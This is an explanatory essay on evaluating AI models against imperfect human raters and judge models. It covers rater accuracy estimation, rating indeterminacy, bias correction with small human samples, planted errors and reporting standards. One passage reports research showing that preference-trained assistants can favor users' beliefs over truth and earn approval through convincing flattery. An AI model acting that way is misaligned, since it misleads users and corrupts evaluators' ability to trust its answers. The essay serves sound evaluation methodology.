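Misreading and ignorance, which are clearly errors, account for about a quarter of the disagreements. The best example of rating indeterminacy is that raters give different weights to importance and novelty. A company that funds research could remove much of this indeterminacy by telling raters to count importance twice as much as novelty, but it would then be measuring agreement with its own priorities. If it has no priorities, it should let raters mark every choice they consider defensible and count the model wrong only when it picks a choice they didn't mark.

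*TASTE* keeps only the pairs on which raters are confident, which produces a cleaner reference but narrows what the score covers. The 135 proposals could form 9,045 pairs, and the test uses 92 that a confident researcher found far apart. Someone choosing between good proposals will mostly be comparing ones that are closer together.

Disagreements over what an experiment would find are different because someone could run the experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results as the reference. Models designed a series of experiments on eight research problems while a fixed AI agent wrote the code, and 24 human experts provided the comparison. The best expert attempt used 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

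In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a different reference, the work that human researchers went on to publish. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with 2026 publications in the same fields. By that measure, the models fell well short of the human researchers.

All three tests are presented as measures of research taste, but models score below experts on two and above experts on the third. The tests also require different skills: choosing between proposals, designing experiments and thinking of new projects. Even for a single task, the result can depend on the reference. Researchers choose topics partly because they are fashionable or easy to fund, so a model that proposed better projects than the field chose in 2026 would score badly on *IdeaTaste*.

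## Scoring AI systems with fallible raters

Scoring a model against human raters measures how often the model agrees with them, not how often it is right. If raters correctly judge whether a summary contains a false statement 80% of the time, a model that is always right will agree with them only 80% of the time.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
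| Right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the raters' | 90% | 74% |
| Copies the raters, including their mistakes | 80% | 100% |

The least accurate of the three models gets the best score. The perfect model disagrees with the raters whenever they are wrong, so it scores 80%. The 90% accurate model agrees with them when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), so it scores 74%.

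If the validator knows the raters' accuracy, *r*, and the errors are independent, the model's true accuracy follows from the agreement:

true accuracy = (agreement − 1 + r) ÷ (2r − 1)

For the second model, this gives 0.54 ÷ 0.6, or 90%. If the errors are not independent, an agreement of 74% is compatible with any true accuracy from 54%, if the model is always wrong where the raters are wrong, to 94%, if it is always right there. An agreement of 85% would imply an impossible accuracy of 108%, so either the model shares some of the raters' mistakes or the raters are better than the validator thought.

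### Estimating the raters' accuracy from their votes

Validators seldom know how accurate their raters are, but if at least three raters judge each item, they can estimate the raters' accuracy from the pattern of disagreements, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method resembles triple collocation, but it applies to categories instead of numbers.

Suppose raters A, B and C each check the same 1,000 summaries. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that half the summaries contain a false statement and that each rater is equally good at recognizing false and sound ones. (The full method estimates these rates too.)

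| Votes | Summaries | Majority right, first estimate | Majority right, final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 510 | 99% | 99% |
| A against B and C | 110 | 70% | 51% |
| B against A and C | 150 | 83% | 84% |
| C against A and B | 230 | 93% | 94% |

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer. The others outvote A on 110 summaries, so A's provisional accuracy is 89%. B's is 85% and C's is 77%.
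2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely the majority is to be right in each row. When A stands alone, either A is right and the others are both wrong (0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031), or A is wrong and they are both right (0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072). The majority is therefore right with a probability of 0.072 ÷ 0.103, or 70%.
3. Recalculate each rater's accuracy with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers. A now has 88%, B 82% and C 72%.
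4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 90%, 80% and 70%.

When A disagrees with B and C, the final estimate is that the two sides are about equally likely to be right. A validator using majority votes would mark a model wrong every time it sided with A. Scoring with these estimates gives the model 0.49 of a point for siding with A and 0.51 for siding with B and C.

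In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists who use AI to label data, Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain that the method requires each rater to do better than chance. It also requires that, among items with the same right answer, one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely. This second condition often fails. Suppose B and C both trust fluent writing, always vote alike and are right 75% of the time, while A is right 90% of the time and errs independently. Out of 1,000 summaries, all three agree on 700, and A disagrees with the other two on 300. The method then estimates that B and C are always right and that A, the best rater, is right 70% of the time. The votes alone can't reveal the error, because two perfect raters and one who is right 70% of the time would produce the same counts.

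Replacing the three people with three judge models makes this problem worse. Dell and Rambachan cite research showing that leading models tend to fail on the same items, and that more capable models make more similar errors. They suggest working out how much shared error it would take to overturn a conclusion. Suppose any two of three judge models agree on 82% of items. If their errors are independent, each model is 90% accurate. If all three are misled in the same way on 5% of items and err independently on the rest, the same agreement rate implies an accuracy of about 85%. If they are misled in the same way on 10% of items, it implies 80%. A validator who needs judges that are at least 85% accurate therefore has to show that all three are misled in the same way on no more than about 5% of items, which requires some items with known answers.

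### Scoring against the whole distribution of ratings

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every item has one right answer. When an item has no single right answer, which is called rating indeterminacy, a validator can instead compare the model's ratings with the share of raters who chose each option.

Suppose six of ten raters call one comment toxic and all ten call another toxic. Majority voting treats both labels as equally certain. A simple distributional score takes the difference between the share of raters who call a comment toxic and the share of the judge model's repeated verdicts that are "toxic", then squares it to get a penalty. A judge that calls the first comment toxic half the time gets a penalty of (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01, and one that never calls it toxic gets 0.36. A judge that never calls the second comment toxic gets a penalty of 1.

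This assumes the split reflects defensible readings, but four inattentive raters could also produce a 6-to-4 vote. It also takes many raters, because with only ten, the 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

Even a large panel can leave out what the validator needs to know if each rater has to choose one option. Here are 100 raters' views of two comments:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
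| --- | --- | --- |
| Only "toxic" is defensible | 20 | 35 |
| Only "not toxic" is defensible | 50 | 65 |
| Both are defensible | 30 | 0 |
| Votes for "toxic" if raters must choose | 35 | 35 |
| Raters who accept "toxic" | 50 | 35 |

If the 30 undecided raters split evenly, the two comments receive identical forced votes. But a forum that removes any comment at least half of raters consider possibly toxic should remove the first and keep the second. A judge model can also appear wrong when its underlying judgments match the raters' exactly. If it labels every doubtful case "toxic", it will call the first comment toxic 50% of the time, compared with 35% for the raters.

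*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested how forcing human raters to pick one option affects a company's choice of judge model, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judge that best matched these forced votes performed as much as 31% worse in use than the judge chosen with "response sets", in which a rater marks every defensible option. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh when scored against forced votes. The ranking is of little use now that those models are old, but the problem doesn't depend on them.

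The 31% figure depends on a simulation. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice human votes, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who chose one option would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis for a range of assumptions. They could measure this rate directly only for the judge models, which answered in both formats. When rating the fluency of summaries, judges that had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one between 10% and 53% of the time. If people vary as much, forced-choice votes are a poor basis for comparing them with models.

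The best remedy is to write instructions that tell raters what to do when more than one answer is defensible, for example by adding a "maybe" option for those cases. If that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend response sets. A company that already has a large set of forced votes can collect both forced votes and response sets for a small sample, then use the sample to adjust the rest. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. With forced votes alone, the best measure was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, which heavily penalizes a judge for rarely giving a rating that many people chose.

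### Correcting a judge model with a few human ratings

Scoring every output is affordable with a judge model but not with careful human raters. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by measuring the judge's bias on a small human-rated sample and subtracting that bias from the judge's result on a much larger set. Angelopoulos and colleagues named the method in 2023, although Dell and Rambachan trace the idea to 1990s work on survey errors.

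Suppose a judge model passes 82% of 10,000 outputs. The judge and careful human raters also score 400 further outputs, drawn at random from the same source:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans pass | 288 | 12 | 300 |
| Humans fail | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Total | 332 | 68 | 400 |

On these 400, the judge passes 83% and the humans pass 75%, so the judge is 8 points too generous. The corrected pass rate is

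82% − (83% − 75%) = 74%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) bases the margin of error on a variance with two parts. The first, the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000, is tiny. The second is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdicts and the human ratings, divided by 400. Together they give a margin of 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 points for the 400 human ratings alone.

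The correction removes the judge's bias relative to the human raters but leaves the raters' own bias in place. If the raters miss subtle errors, so that their pass rate is 5 points too high, the corrected rate will be too, and more ratings from the same people won't help. Lenders would have the same problem if they corrected an AVM against appraisals that followed the contract price.

The human-rated sample must also be a random sample of the outputs being scored. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports a check in which one author rated 200 responses without seeing the judge model's labels. The author and the judge agreed on 80%, with a kappa of 0.598. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses the author considered safe, or 16%. Across the whole benchmark, however, the judge flagged only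 7.5% of one model's responses and 0.63% of another's. The 200 responses can't have been typical of the benchmark, so nobody could use them to correct either rate.

A purely random sample wastes raters' time when failures are rare, since 400 outputs with a 1% failure rate would contain about four failures. The validator can instead have people rate half of the outputs the judge flags and 2% of the rest, then weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection (2 for a flagged output, 50 for any other). Dell and Rambachan warn against rating only outputs that contain certain keywords, because outputs without them have no chance of selection and weighting the rated outputs cannot correct for their absence.

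Another correction uses the judge's two error rates. In the table, the judge passes 96% of the outputs that humans pass and 44% of those they fail, which gives a corrected rate of (82 − 44) ÷ (96 − 44), or 73%. This correction can be reused on a new set with a different share of good outputs, but only if the two rates stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the subtraction method to search engines, where people rate single documents but the score applies to a whole list of results.

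Many researchers skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that this is unsafe. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding in simulated tests on raw judge scores peaked at the level researchers call "almost perfect". Suppose people would pass 75% of each of two chatbots' outputs, but the judge passes 75% of the first's and 78% of the second's because the second's are longer. The judge could still agree with people on 97% of the second chatbot's outputs. With 5,000 outputs from each chatbot, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 2,000 tests, so the second chatbot would look clearly better.

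### How many human ratings a judge model saves

In the example, the judge reduced the margin of error only from 4.2 to 3.7 points. A weighted average of the corrected rate and the humans' 75% is slightly more precise. The best weights are about two-thirds for the corrected rate and one-third for the humans' rate, which give 74.3% with a margin of 3.4 points. About 610 human ratings alone would give the same margin, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added as much precision as 210 more careful human ratings. If a careful rating costs $20, using the judge saved about $4,200.

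More verdicts from the same judge would hardly add to this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with yes-or-no verdicts no unbiased correction of this kind can multiply the value of the human ratings by more than

1 ÷ (1 − squared correlation between judge and humans)

The squared correlation here is 0.36, so even with a million verdicts from the judge, the 400 human ratings would give an estimate no more precise than about 625 human ratings alone. Under Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. This judge is therefore borderline, although it agrees with the humans on 86% of outputs.

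Dorner and colleagues' main result limits how much a judge can reduce the human ratings needed to evaluate new models, which may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the correct scores no more often than the tested model gets the task right, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human ratings. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, it can reduce the number by at most a factor of four. In their experiments, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, but the proof holds for any judge, including a crowd of non-experts.

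Dorner and colleagues cite an even more modest result from a 2018 study, in which nearly the same method, applied to the automatic text scores of the time, saved only about 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a judge corrected with the paper's own method is more precise than human ratings alone only under some conditions. Dell and Rambachan think a couple of hundred high-quality human ratings are often enough when the judge is reasonably accurate and the question is yes-or-no.

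The savings can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a program that can be run against tests. They don't carry over from one model to another. A judge's bias depends on which model's outputs it is scoring, so the validator needs new human ratings for every model in a comparison. Without them, a judge that agrees with the correct scores 86% of the time could score one model up to 14 points too high and another up to 14 points too low.

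### Models that match or exceed their raters

All these corrections rely on the careful human ratings being right. Once a model is better than its raters, improving it can lower its score. Suppose a reference is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If a model answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, it agrees with the reference on 95, because both are wrong on the remaining 15. If it answers 15 others correctly instead of 5, agreement falls to 85, and a perfect model agrees on only 80. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on such questions, agreement with the reference always ranks models in reverse order of accuracy when every tested model is right wherever the reference is.

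**Planted errors** give the validator some answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The validator takes outputs known to be sound, inserts one error into half of them, and counts how many errors the raters catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly flag. Suppose the raters catch 60% of the planted errors and flag 5% of the sound outputs. If they then flag 17% of a new model's outputs, the model's true error rate is (17 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or about 22%.

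Using planted errors to estimate how many errors raters miss assumes that the model's own errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. A strong model has probably corrected its obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones look right. If raters catch only 30% of these, the true error rate is 48%. The validator should therefore plant errors of several kinds, including errors that earlier models made and raters missed.

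*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) used the same design to test whether an AI model can check laboratory results. The test had one verified chemistry report and five versions with planted errors. The model, an unidentified one on the free ChatGPT page, noticed three of the errors when asked for a routine evaluation. It found the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It recognized that one report had the wrong units but still got the corrected calculation wrong, so a validator should score finding an error separately from fixing it. The model also raised some unfounded doubts about the verified report, which a test with only flawed reports would have missed. With five errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Lavinda cites a larger study by Omar and colleagues, who planted a false detail in each medical case. Six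 models repeated or elaborated on that detail in 50% to 83% of outputs.

**Expert adjudication** uses better judges only where ordinary raters and the model disagree. If raters are right on 80% of 1,000 summaries from the opening example, and a model whose errors are independent of theirs is right on 90%, they disagree on 260. Experts who are always right would side with the model on 180 of these. If the validator assumes that the other 740 answers are right, the model scores 92%, slightly above its true 90%, because it and the raters were both wrong on 20 summaries. The model that copies the raters never disagrees with them, so its score stays at 100%. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the agreements, and they shouldn't know which answer came from the model.

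Experts also disagree, and *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, describes a procedure for settling their disagreements. A senior expert settles each one, and the company rewrites the instructions when experts repeatedly disagree on the same point. Where experts reasonably differ, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. When two experts followed the finished instructions to rate AI-written news answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.69 to 0.83 on the quality of sources and 0.72 on neutrality. If the experts differ in their values, recording both answers as defensible would be better than deciding by a final vote.

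**Delayed outcomes** can settle some questions that no expert can. A validator can score a model's forecast of a bill's passage after the legislature votes, and its prediction of an experiment's result after someone runs the experiment. The validator must record the model's answers before the outcome is known. Outcomes can also be missing for a reason connected to the model, as they are for canceled home sales. If a company uses a model to decide which software changes to adopt, it never learns how the rejected ones would have worked. To estimate this, it could adopt a small random share of them in a test environment.

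Such references matter more if developers train models to win raters' approval, because a model can earn approval by being right or by being convincing. Lavinda cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that assistants trained on human preferences can favor a user's beliefs over the truth, and that preference ratings may reward convincingly written flattery. That work is evidence that models have an incentive to persuade, but it doesn't measure how much more persuasive a particular round of training makes them.

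A validator can measure how often raters approve wrong answers by using questions whose answers the validator knows but the raters don't. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training. Raters approve 90% of its right answers both times, but their approval of its wrong answers rises from 30% to 60%. Overall approval rises from 60% to 75% without any improvement in accuracy. The important figure is the approval rate for wrong answers, which validators can't calculate in an ordinary evaluation because nobody has established which answers are wrong.

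### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can make few of these checks from published results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and measure combinations, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

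For a system scored by raters or a judge model, the report should include:

1. **The instructions and the options.** Give the full wording, and say whether raters could mark more than one answer.
2. **Who produced the reference.** State the raters' number, expertise and time per item, and what they saw before rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) sets a good example by disclosing that only 15 of its 54 reference cases on code quality have human expert scores. A model calibrated on those experts labeled the other 39, so agreement on most cases is agreement with a model.
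3. **The individual ratings.** A majority label can't be turned back into a distribution, and without separate votes nobody can estimate the raters' accuracy.
4. **The judge model's version and complete prompt, including any examples.** *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples in a judge's prompt. An excess of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on one video question benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal excess of "no" examples left the judge close to the human consensus. The paper recommends balancing the examples, repeating the test with at least four different selections of them, and reporting the mean and spread.
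5. **How the human-rated sample was chosen, and the full table of judge verdicts against human ones.** Readers can then calculate kappa, the corrected rate and its margin of error for themselves. Report the uncorrected rate next to the corrected one.
6. **The number of outputs per prompt.** A prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time will show none in five attempts 95% of the time. In Broadwater and Broadwater's tests of the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall rate of unsafe responses was 7.5% with either 5 or 150 attempts per prompt. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.
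7. **Results on planted errors**, with separate figures for errors caught and sound outputs wrongly flagged.
8. **Links between the model and its reference.** Say whether the developer trained the model on ratings by the same people or with the same judge, and whether the judge belongs to the same family of models.
9. **What a misleading result could cause.** *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of disclosure questions for users of judge models, asks for this along with the limits of the evaluation. A judge that is 8 points too generous may do little harm when a company compares two drafts of a slogan, but it could lead a hospital to adopt a system that gives wrong advice.
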